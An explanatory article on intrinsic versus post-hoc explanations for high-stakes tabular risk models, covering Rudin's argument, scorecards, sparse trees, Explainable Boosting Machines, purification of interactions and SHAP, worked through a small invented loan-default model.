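# Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations for high-stakes tabular models, with attention weights compared with SHAP

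## Tabular predictions and the two kinds of explanation

Hospitals and lenders keep much of what they know about people as tabular data. Each row of a table is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age, blood pressure or the number of missed payments. A risk model turns a row into a score, such as the chance that a patient will need intensive care or that an applicant will stop repaying. Someone then has to explain the score to a doctor who doubts it or to an applicant whom the lender has turned down. US law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial.

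There are two ways to get those reasons. Some models are simple enough that a person can read the explanation off the model itself. For the rest, an analyst applies a separate method after training. The most common choice is SHAP, a family of methods that use a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide a prediction among the features. Neural networks that use a mechanism called attention produce weights that look like a record of which features mattered. Researchers disagree about whether the weights can be read that way, and so about whether these networks belong with the readable models.

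### From a table row to a risk score

Many risk models add up evidence on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A log-odds score f converts back to a probability through the formula 1/(1+e^(−f)). Log-odds suit addition because they can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

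A small invented loan model will serve as the running example. It has two features. L is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment and 0 otherwise; H is 1 if the applicant uses a large share of their card limit and 0 otherwise. The score, in log-odds of default, is

f = −2 + 1·L + 1.5·H + 1·L·H

which gives four possible results:

| Late payment (L) | High card use (H) | Score f | Default probability |
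|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, which counts only when both features are present. Even in a model this small, the effect of a late payment therefore depends on card use. It adds 1 to the score of someone with low card use and 2 to the score of someone with high card use.

Real models have dozens or hundreds of features, and a computer fits the models to past cases. Gradient-boosted trees are a standard choice. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. One small tree is easy to read, but several hundred are too many for a person to follow at once.

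A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers first built for language. It turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and updates the representations layer by layer by mixing them. Attention weights set how much of each representation goes into the mix, and they are non-negative and sum to one over the inputs. In a table, the inputs are usually the features. According to *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), most recent deep learning methods for tables are attention-based. The newest kind, the tabular foundation model, is a transformer pretrained on many tables. It makes predictions on a new table by using that table's training rows as context.

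### What the terms mean

An intrinsic explanation comes from the parts of the model that compute the prediction. For the applicant with L = H = 1, the loan model's intrinsic explanation is the sum −2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. When a person can follow the whole computation in this way, the model is a glass-box model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that queries or analyses the finished model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as schools with incompatible beliefs. The intrinsic school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the post-hoc school holds that black-box models can be explained too, however hard that may be.

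Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) points out that a decision tree small enough to take in at a glance is a global explanation of every prediction it makes. The loan formula is also global, and putting in one applicant's values makes it local. SHAP instead starts with explanations of single predictions, and analysts pool many of them to describe the whole model.

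Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Suppose the lender told the applicant that a short employment history was why the application was rejected. The applicant might well believe this, even though the loan model has no such feature, whereas an obviously silly reason would at least prompt someone to check. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out this distinction for language models, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness carries legal consequences.

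Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it, retrains the model or alters the input slightly. It is useful, but alone it proves little about whether the explanation is correct, because a method that attributed every rejection to card use would be perfectly stable.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known attack on post-hoc explanation is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a preprint by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that became a journal article in 2019. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that should replicate most of what the black box does.

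"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because under that definition an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, and we could discard the black box. Suppose an analyst approximates the loan model with a formula that has no interaction term. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, the least-squares fit is −2.25 + 1.5·L + 2·H, which misses each of the four scores by 0.25. It also puts the effect of a late payment at 1.5 for everybody, when the true effect is 1 for some applicants and 2 for the others.

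If a copy agrees with the original model 90% of the time, the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is among the 10% of cases where the copy is wrong. Even a copy that matches the predictions can use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of re-arrest that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so the linear model could have put weight on race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Correlated columns are common in tabular data, so the problem extends well beyond criminal justice.

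The second step concerns accuracy, because a hospital might accept poor explanations if black boxes predicted much better. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well after careful preparation of the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead entered an additive model, which calculates its score by adding up a separate curve for each feature. The model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance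 between interpretable models and black boxes on that data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) extends the claim to most methods in many domains, with some caveats.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about what data tend to be like. A large set also means that a small change in the training data may lead to a quite different model, with a different explanation. Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets an expert choose among equally good models, but it may be a problem for a lender that retrains every few months and wants to give consistent reasons.

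Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, and suggests two possible rules. A mandate would prohibit deploying a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals depend heavily on the claim that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy, and the mandate would have no force where the black box is more accurate.

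### The replies

One reply challenges the definition of an explanation. Rudin's first step applies to explanations that are approximate copies of a model, like the simplified loan formula above, but an explanation can also break a model into parts without approximating it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes Shapley values exactly for tree-based models. The attributions, one number per feature, add up to the model's output, and repeating the computation gives the same numbers. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) makes the more general point that any function can be written as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. This sum is exactly equal to the original model. When the model has no interactions between features, SHAP recovers the separate curve for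 each feature, apart from a constant shift.

Exact explanations quickly become too long to read. Two features give the loan model four terms, counting the constant, and each further feature doubles the number, so a table with 20 columns can need more than a million. The explanation becomes readable only when someone folds the interactions into one number per feature. In the loan model, this means adding the extra point that appears when L and H are both 1 to the two features' totals, which no longer show that it came from the combination. The attributions still add up, but they don't determine what the model would do with the next applicant.

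Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry as a theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They consider every model that a person thinks possible and that gives the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions those models could make on other cases. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because for any finite sample of other cases and any choice of predictions on it, there is a tree that makes those predictions and has the same attributions for the case being explained. If the person knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative.

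It is less clear how far this result applies in practice. The proof assumes continuous features, for which two cases almost never share an exact value, but a credit file contains many yes-or-no columns where they do. Boosted trees also have limited depth, though the limit is very loose, since reproducing a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 can take a single tree of depth up to 3,000. The negative result even covers additive models whose curves may be arbitrarily jagged, although SHAP reports each feature's contribution correctly for these models. Each contribution is only one point on a feature's curve and reveals little about the rest. Someone who can see the whole curve is better off, which supports Rudin's side even if the explanations are true.

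Other defenders accept that explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them useless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science relies on useful distortions. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they never interacted, yet it still explains how gases behave, because the distortion leaves out only what makes no difference. Sullivan finds, however, that the distortions in the leading feature-importance methods are often not harmless in this way. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, are more hopeful. They argue that an explanation can help a clinician judge when to trust a model even if it does not replicate the model's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately with highlighted images than with the black box alone. That experiment used images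 rather than tabular data, though, and they also cite a study in which post-hoc explanations made the joint performance of people and model worse.

The remaining argument for complex models is that they predict better on some tasks. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees predicted better than linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. They also simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship with body mass index less linear, the linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features. A simple model of the wrong form can therefore misrepresent the data even when its own workings are fully transparent. However, the linear model is a weak comparison here, since an additive model could have fit the curve.

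The leading tabular models have also changed since Rudin wrote. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes TabArena as a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the full leaderboard of 99 methods from November 2026, on which the pretrained model Kumo-Tabular wins about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. A win rate does not measure the size of the wins, so the margins could be too small to matter to a hospital. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) still holds that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability need not arise on tabular data, but it cites Rudin for this and offers no new measurements.

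### Why attention is hard to place

Attention weights can reasonably be called intrinsic because they are part of the model's computation and don't have to be estimated by a second model. Madsen and colleagues include early attention models among their examples of the intrinsic school, along with decision trees and linear regression. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends using the weights in an explanation when the aim is faithfulness to the model's architecture.

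An attention weight may not show how much a feature contributed to a decision, because the representation it multiplies can already contain information about other features. Consider a transformer version of the loan model, with one representation for late payment and one for card use. Its first layer mixes the two, so the late-payment representation now also carries information about card use. If the last layer gives that representation a weight of 0.9, the weight accurately describes the last step, but the late payment doesn't necessarily account for 90% of the decision, because by then the representation may consist mostly of card use. Madsen and colleagues make this objection about older networks for text, where a black-box component produces the representations before attention weighs them. The objection also applies to a transformer for tables, which mixes its features again in every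 layer.

A person also cannot follow the rest of the computation. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of the internals of a well-known tabular foundation model, describes the processing as opaque, although its experiments found some interpretable structure. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still treats whether the attention mechanism can serve as an explanation as an open research question.

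Like attention, some other designs make only part of a model readable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a model that ends with a linear score, fitted separately for each case, and reports each feature's contribution to it. Those contributions explain the final score, but not how the model chose the earlier cases to compare with or how it arrived at the coefficients.

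## Models whose own formula is the explanation

The main glass-box models for tabular data are integer scorecards, sparse decision trees and additive models. Rudin's objection to simplified copies does not apply to them. But readers who can follow a model's formula may still interpret it in several ways, and even from a correct interpretation they may learn less about patients or applicants than they think.

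### Integer scorecards

A scorecard makes a prediction by adding a few whole numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 4.0%, and the maximum score of 6 corresponds to 18.2%. The loan model can also be written as a scorecard, with 2 points for a late payment, 3 for high card use and 2 more if both apply. Its log-odds are −2 plus half the points.

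A panel of experts chose the CHADS2 points. Other developers fit a linear model and round its coefficients, but rounding can damage the predictions, and it ignores the fact that changing one coefficient changes the best values for the rest. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM that searches directly for the whole-number points that minimise

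average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of features used)

The logistic loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome. C₀ is the penalty for each feature, so a feature stays on the card only if it reduces the average loss by more than C₀. The user limits the points to a range such as −5 to 5 and can add other rules, for example requiring the card to use between five and ten features.

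The algorithm splits the possible cards into regions, calculates a lower bound on the objective in each region, and discards any region whose bound is worse than the best card found so far. When no remaining region can contain a better card, the best card found is proven optimal for the training data. On a difficult synthetic problem with 50,000 rows and 20 features, the algorithm came within 10% of the optimum after 9 minutes and found the best card after 234 minutes. Ustun and Rudin report that many real datasets take only minutes.

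The proof is useful when a card predicts badly. If a hospital insists on five features and the best possible five-feature card is poor, the hospital knows that its limit is the cause. With a hand-rounded card, it can't tell whether the limit is too strict or a better five-feature card exists.

### Sparse trees

Decision trees handle combinations of features more naturally than scorecards. As a tree, the loan model splits applicants first by card use and then by late payment, which gives four leaves with the four default probabilities. A rejected applicant's explanation is the path to their leaf, which is high card use and a late payment. The path doesn't divide the score between these two conditions. This avoids an awkward choice about how to divide it, but the applicant can't see which condition mattered more.

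CART, the classic method for growing decision trees, dates from 1984. It picks the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never revises earlier splits, so a poor early choice can make the tree larger than necessary. Newer methods minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty for every leaf. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on a standard test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT produced one with 9.

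*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) describes how GOSDT proves that its tree is optimal or, if the user stops it early, reports how far from optimal the tree might be. GOSDT works best with a small or medium number of features. In 2021, such methods could handle thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) sped up the search with guesses from a boosted model. On the COMPAS data and FICO's credit data, this version predicted about as well as a commercial optimal-tree product and was generally faster.

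### Additive models and the EBM

Additive models have the general form

score = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and the second sum covers a few selected pairs of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The plotted curves and a two-dimensional map for each pair form the global explanation, and their values for one person's row form the local explanation.

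Statisticians have fitted such models since the 1980s, at first with smooth curves called splines. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released the best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), in Microsoft's open-source package *InterpretML* (2019). An EBM uses boosted trees but restricts each to a single feature, except in the pairwise terms it adds at the end.

Training starts by dividing each feature's range into bins, which then stay fixed, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains. Every curve is flat at first. The algorithm calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the real outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a very small tree to them using only one feature, say age. With the default of two leaves, the tree is a single cut, such as at age 60, with a number on each side. The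 algorithm multiplies both numbers by a low learning rate and adds them to the age curve. It then does the same for blood pressure, using the updated residuals, and for every other feature before returning to age. The rounds continue until predictions on held-back data stop improving.

The low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering much. If the first tree used age and took a full-sized step, it would absorb everything age shares with blood pressure. When each step is only a percent or two of full size, the algorithm fits trees for both features many times to nearly the same residuals. Because each tree uses only one feature, thousands of age trees add up to a single function of age. The software stores this function as a table with one number per bin, and a prediction only requires looking up each feature's number and adding them.

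The software also repeats the process on different random samples of the training data, 14 times by default, and averages the results. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), which applied EBMs to pregnancy data, notes that averaging makes the curves smoother and provides confidence intervals for them.

The EBM adds pairwise terms last, in steps that Caruana (2020), a co-developer, describes in lecture slides. The algorithm freezes the single-feature curves and calculates their residuals. A table with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, so a procedure called FAST ranks them with a crude test. For each pair, it cuts both features once, which divides the cases into four groups, and checks how well one number per group fits the residuals. The user chooses how many of the top pairs to keep, and the algorithm boosts those in rotation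 too.

Neural additive models keep the same formula but replace the trees with one small neural network per feature. Each network has only one input, so its function can be plotted in full and nobody has to look inside the network. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews several versions of these models.

Analysts can also force a curve to move in only one direction, so that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk of default. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation recommends doing this after training. If analysts impose the rule during training, the algorithm may compensate through a correlated feature, which makes the violation harder to see. Correcting the curve after training does not change the pairwise terms, so if the feature also belongs to a pair, predictions may still violate the rule for some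 applicants.

### One function, several explanations

The loan model's formula seems to settle what each part contributed to an applicant's score. But another formula gives exactly the same four scores:

f = −2 + 2·L + 2.5·H − 1·(L or H)

The last term applies to anyone with at least one of the two problems. The original formula adds a point of risk for having both, whereas the only joint term in this one subtracts a point. Both formulas describe the same model, so no test could show that one is right and the other wrong.

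Lengerich, Tan and colleagues show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) that this problem affects additive models with interactions in general, because effects can move between a pairwise term and the single-feature terms. They propose a convention, called purification, under which an interaction contains only what single features cannot express. This requires every row and column of the interaction's table to average zero, weighted by how common the cases are.

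Suppose 10% of loan applicants have a late payment, 50% have high card use, and the two are independent. Among applicants with a late payment, the interaction is worth 1 for the half with high card use and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. Purification moves that 0.5 to the late-payment term, which leaves +0.5 and −0.5 in the interaction. It then does the same for card use, where the averages are 0.05 for high use and −0.05 for low use. Finally, it shifts each single-feature term to average zero and adds the difference to the constant, which becomes the average score of all applicants, −1.1.

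| Part of the score for L = H = 1 | Original formula | Purified, 10% have a late payment | Purified, 50% have a late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Late payment | 1 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| High card use | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The prediction is 1.5 in every column, and the columns also agree for the other three kinds of applicant. But the largest single reason is card use in the original formula and late payment in the first purified version. The original compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem, while the purified version compares them with the average applicant. High card use contributes little in the purified version because half of all applicants have it. If late payments were equally common, card use would be the largest reason again.

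Real models show the same effect. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with pairwise interactions on Californian house prices, and the raw map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this. An EBM is less exposed because it fits single features first, and purification barely changed its age curve for intensive-care patients. But purification noticeably changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, so the pairwise terms had still absorbed some of that feature's own effect.

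Purification makes the explanation unique only after someone chooses the population. Lengerich and colleagues say the true data distribution is the correct choice but is seldom known. When they trained models to imitate COMPAS, the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the estimate of the distribution they used. A lender would also have to decide whether the population should be all applicants or only the people it lends to.

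### Correlated features

Purification determines how to write one function, but when features are correlated, training can also produce different functions that predict equally well. Suppose a credit file contains two identical columns for late payments, L and L′. The term 1·L could become 0.5·L + 0.5·L′, or even 3·L − 2·L′, in which case a late payment in the second column would seem to lower the risk. The three versions give different scores only when an applicant's two columns differ, which never happens in the training data.

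To measure how much this matters in practice, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of generalized additive model (GAM), without pairwise terms, on ten datasets from healthcare, criminal justice, finance and retail. They repeated each training run five times. Four kinds, including the EBM and a spline model, were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other in average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But their curves often showed different patterns in the same data.

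The standard EBM differed most clearly from a greedy variant, which at every step boosted whichever feature reduced the error most. On the COMPAS data, the standard EBM's curve for race showed a clear effect, while the greedy version's was almost flat. Chang and colleagues warn that the greedy model could have picked up the same pattern through stronger features correlated with race. An auditor who saw only the flat curve might therefore wrongly conclude that race played no part.

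They also argue that models relying on few features serve small groups worse. On COMPAS, the greedy model's loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, the data included only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native Americans. The census income data had larger groups, and there the greedy model's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category, compared with 5% higher overall.

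*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains how greedy training can produce such differences. In ordinary boosted trees, the first tree to use one of two correlated features removes part of their shared signal from the residuals. Credit then tends to build up on that feature, even if its initial advantage was tiny. Rotation spreads the credit more evenly, which makes it harder to overlook a feature such as race. However, an even split is still a product of the training method, and the data give no reason to prefer it to any other split.

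The standard EBM has become greedier since Chang and colleagues tested it. In GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions*, a developer explains that pure rotation tended to overfit some features and underfit others, and that this may have caused some of the jaggedness in EBM curves. Since February 2024, the default has mixed rotation with greedy steps, and it now takes ten greedy steps for each step in rotation. InterpretML warns that the change may alter the curves. The favourable results for the EBM therefore apply to an older algorithm, which users can restore by switching off the greedy steps.

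Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the underlying problem on simulated data, where the true causes are known. The outcome depended directly on three features, and a fourth was closely related to one of them. A neural additive model with the three correct features had an average error of 0.528. Replacing the related feature with the fourth, which had no direct effect on the outcome, gave an error of 0.539. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so accuracy would be a poor guide to the right set of curves.

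*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes a training penalty on correlation between the curves' outputs. Zhang and colleagues tried the penalty on two strongly correlated features. The linear correlation fell as they increased the penalty, but the curves remained nonlinearly related, and it was still hard to tell what either feature contributed. If two columns are identical, the penalty leads the model to use only one, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

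### Too many terms, and columns nobody recognises

Even a correct formula can be too long to use. Rudin cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* states that an EBM predicting a yes-or-no outcome adds three pairwise terms per feature by default, so a table with 20 features produces 20 curves and 60 two-dimensional maps. The same page says that too many pairs make a model less interpretable, and suggests starting with more than necessary and dropping the less important ones. Sorting the terms by size helps with a single applicant, but someone checking the whole model must still look at 80 plots.

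Individual plots can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise maps of EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours that experts can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features, and the version in the main comparison has 15 terms. On a bike-rental dataset with 13 features, its typical error was 66, between 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM that could use 65 pairs. Koike did not test whether people understood the smoother maps better.

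A model's transparency also depends on its input columns. Many analysts build new columns before training, for example by combining dozens of account measurements into a few statistical components. An additive model can provide an exact curve for "component 4", but an applicant can't interpret it unless someone translates the component back into payments and balances. That translation is itself an explanation, and it may introduce errors that the curve doesn't have.

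Simpler data preparation can mislead too. In an intensive-care dataset, Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Staff usually hadn't taken this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332, so the drop came from patients without a measurement. The EBM software now puts missing values in their own bin by default, but that helps only if nobody has already filled them in.

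### What a curve says about causes

The oxygen curve was faithful because the model did lower its prediction at 332. But changing a patient's oxygen level to 332 would not make the patient safer. A curve shows how a model's prediction changes with a feature, and that change may come from how the data were produced.

Treatment creates the same difficulty. In the same data, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure generally rose but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors begin more aggressive treatment, so patients just above a threshold fare better than those just below it. Similarly, a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A hospital that mistook either pattern for a biological effect might withhold the care that produced it.

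The explanation for the dips is plausible, but another experiment in the study weakens it. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' features but generated the outcomes from models they had chosen, so they knew the true curves. Tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175 when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, so at least some of the pattern could come from how trees fit data. Spline models made the opposite mistake and smoothed over sharp changes in the true curves, including the one at 332. Each method was most accurate when the true curve had the shape that method tends to produce, but an analyst with real data can't know the true shape in advance.

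Before anyone looks for the cause of a dip, they need to know whether it could be noise. The EBM's repeated samples provide rough error bars, but reliable ones can require refitting the model many times. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the training so that the model averages its trees instead of adding them up, which allows the uncertainty to be calculated with much less work. A narrow error bar would show that a dip is unlikely to be chance, but an artefact of missing data or treatment can have an error bar as narrow as a real effect's.

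## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

A model with hundreds of trees has no formula that a person could read term by term. SHAP instead queries the model and measures how its expected output changes as more of an applicant's features become known. It then turns those changes into one number per feature, using a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

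### The Shapley value

Suppose M players can work together in any combination. A set of players is a coalition, and v(S) is what coalition S earns. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which the members of S come first and i comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

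Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are the features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

Take the loan applicant with both a late payment and high card use, whose score is 1.5. As before, 10% of all applicants have a late payment, 50% have high card use, and the two are independent. With nothing known about the applicant, the expected score is the average, so v(none) = −1.1. If only the late payment is known, the score could equally well be −1 or 1.5, so v(L) = 0.25. If only the card use is known, there is a 10% chance of 1.5 and a 90% chance of −0.5, so v(H) = −0.3. With both known, v(L, H) = 1.5. Two features can arrive in two orders:

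| Order of arrival | Late payment adds | High card use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Card use first | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.575 | 1.025 |

The two attributions add up to 2.6, the gap between the average score of −1.1 and the applicant's score of 1.5. SHAP gives each feature its own term from the purified formula, 1.35 for the late payment and 0.80 for card use, plus half of the 0.45 for their combination.

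Shapley proved that no other rule has the same four properties. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains them by comparing players to employees. The salaries add up to what the company gains from having staff. An employee who never contributes anything earns nothing. Two employees who would contribute equally to every team earn the same. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately. For a model, the first property is called local accuracy, and the last allows an algorithm to explain each tree in a boosted model separately and add up the results.

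Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule from a different set of properties, including consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as it did before, the feature's attribution must not fall. Some older measures violate this property. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes two small trees that predict risk from fever and cough. The second tree relied more on cough than the first, but gain, a standard measure of importance in trees, gave cough a lower value in the second tree.

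These properties concern v, and applying them directly to the model's formula can be misleading. If the loan model were L + H, it would treat the two features identically, yet our applicant would get 0.9 for the late payment and 0.5 for card use, because late payments are rarer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a similar case and find the result sensible, since the more unusual value moves the score further from the average.

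Splitting the combination's effect in half is a convention too, although people seem to find it natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a tree in which only patients with both fever and cough were at high risk, and asked them to divide a 60-point increase between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is evidence that the split is plausible, but it doesn't make the explanation more faithful, because the model responds to the combination.

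### Who the applicant is compared with

To calculate v(S), SHAP needs values for the features that are not in S, and it usually takes them from background data. It keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, copies the others from a background row, runs the model, and averages the output over all the rows. The final attributions are therefore an average of comparisons with individual people. In the loan example there are only four kinds of people to compare with:

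| Background applicant | Share of all applicants | Share of approved applicants | Late payment gets | Card use gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 45% | 81% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Late payment only | 5% | 9% | 0 | 2.5 |
| High card use only | 45% | 9% | 2 | 0 |
| Both problems | 5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Weighting the rows by their share of all applicants gives the earlier result, 1.575 for the late payment and 1.025 for card use. But a lender might prefer to compare rejected applicants with those it approved. Suppose 10% of approved applicants have a late payment, 10% have high card use, and the two are again independent. The average score in this group is −1.74, the late payment gets 1.395, and card use gets 1.845. Card use is now the main reason for the high score instead of the late payment, although the model and the applicant are the same.

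The change happens because card use cannot explain a difference from someone who also has high card use. Half of all applicants have high card use, compared with a tenth of approved applicants. Both explanations are correct answers to different questions. Laberge and Pequignot present this version of SHAP as an answer to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives person A a higher risk of stroke than person B. An explanation is incomplete unless it states the comparison group. Which group a lender should use is partly a legal matter.

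Analysts often leave the choice of background data to software defaults without noticing. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the standard shap package limits the background to 100 rows when it explains trees. In a random sample of 100 applicants, the number with a late payment could easily be 5 or 15 instead of 10, which is one reason attributions vary between runs. Some analysts replace the sample with a few typical cases found by clustering. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this changes the background distribution, and therefore the quantity SHAP estimates, rather than approximating the same attributions more efficiently.

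### A column that the model never reads

So far the two features have been independent. When features are related, v(S) has two reasonable definitions, which can give very different explanations.

The method described above is interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, which fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. The loan data could also include a column C that always equals L, perhaps a copy of the late-payment record from a second credit bureau, but that the model doesn't use. Changing C never changes the model's output, so C gets zero and the other attributions stay at 1.575 and 1.025.

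Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, instead averages the model's output over the people who share the applicant's known values. C = 1 implies L = 1, so v(C) is 0.25, the same as v(L). Whichever of the two columns is added first gets all the credit for the late payment, and the other gets none. Averaged over the six possible orders, L and C get 0.75 each and card use gets 1.1. Adding a column that the model ignores has made card use the main reason for the score. Its share also rises slightly, because the late payment is now known before card use is added in two-thirds of the orders instead of half.

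Janzing and colleagues use an even simpler case, a model that returns its first feature and ignores an identical second one. Conditional SHAP gives the second feature half of the credit. They argue that the interventional version is the right one, because an explanation of a model should describe what happens when its inputs change. The inputs cause the model's output, regardless of any causal relations between card use and late payments in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and treated the interventional calculation as an approximation that assumes independent features, but Janzing and colleagues consider that calculation better than the original definition.

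The interventional version has its own weakness because it tests the model on combinations of values that cannot occur. To calculate v(L), it keeps L = 1 and copies C from other applicants, 90% of whom have C = 0. No real applicant has L = 1 and C = 0. This is harmless while the model ignores C, but because the two columns are duplicates, training could just as well have produced 3·L − 2·C in place of 1·L. Interventional SHAP would then give 3.375 to L and −1.8 to C, although every real applicant's score is unchanged. Conditional SHAP still gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1.1, because it uses only combinations that occur.

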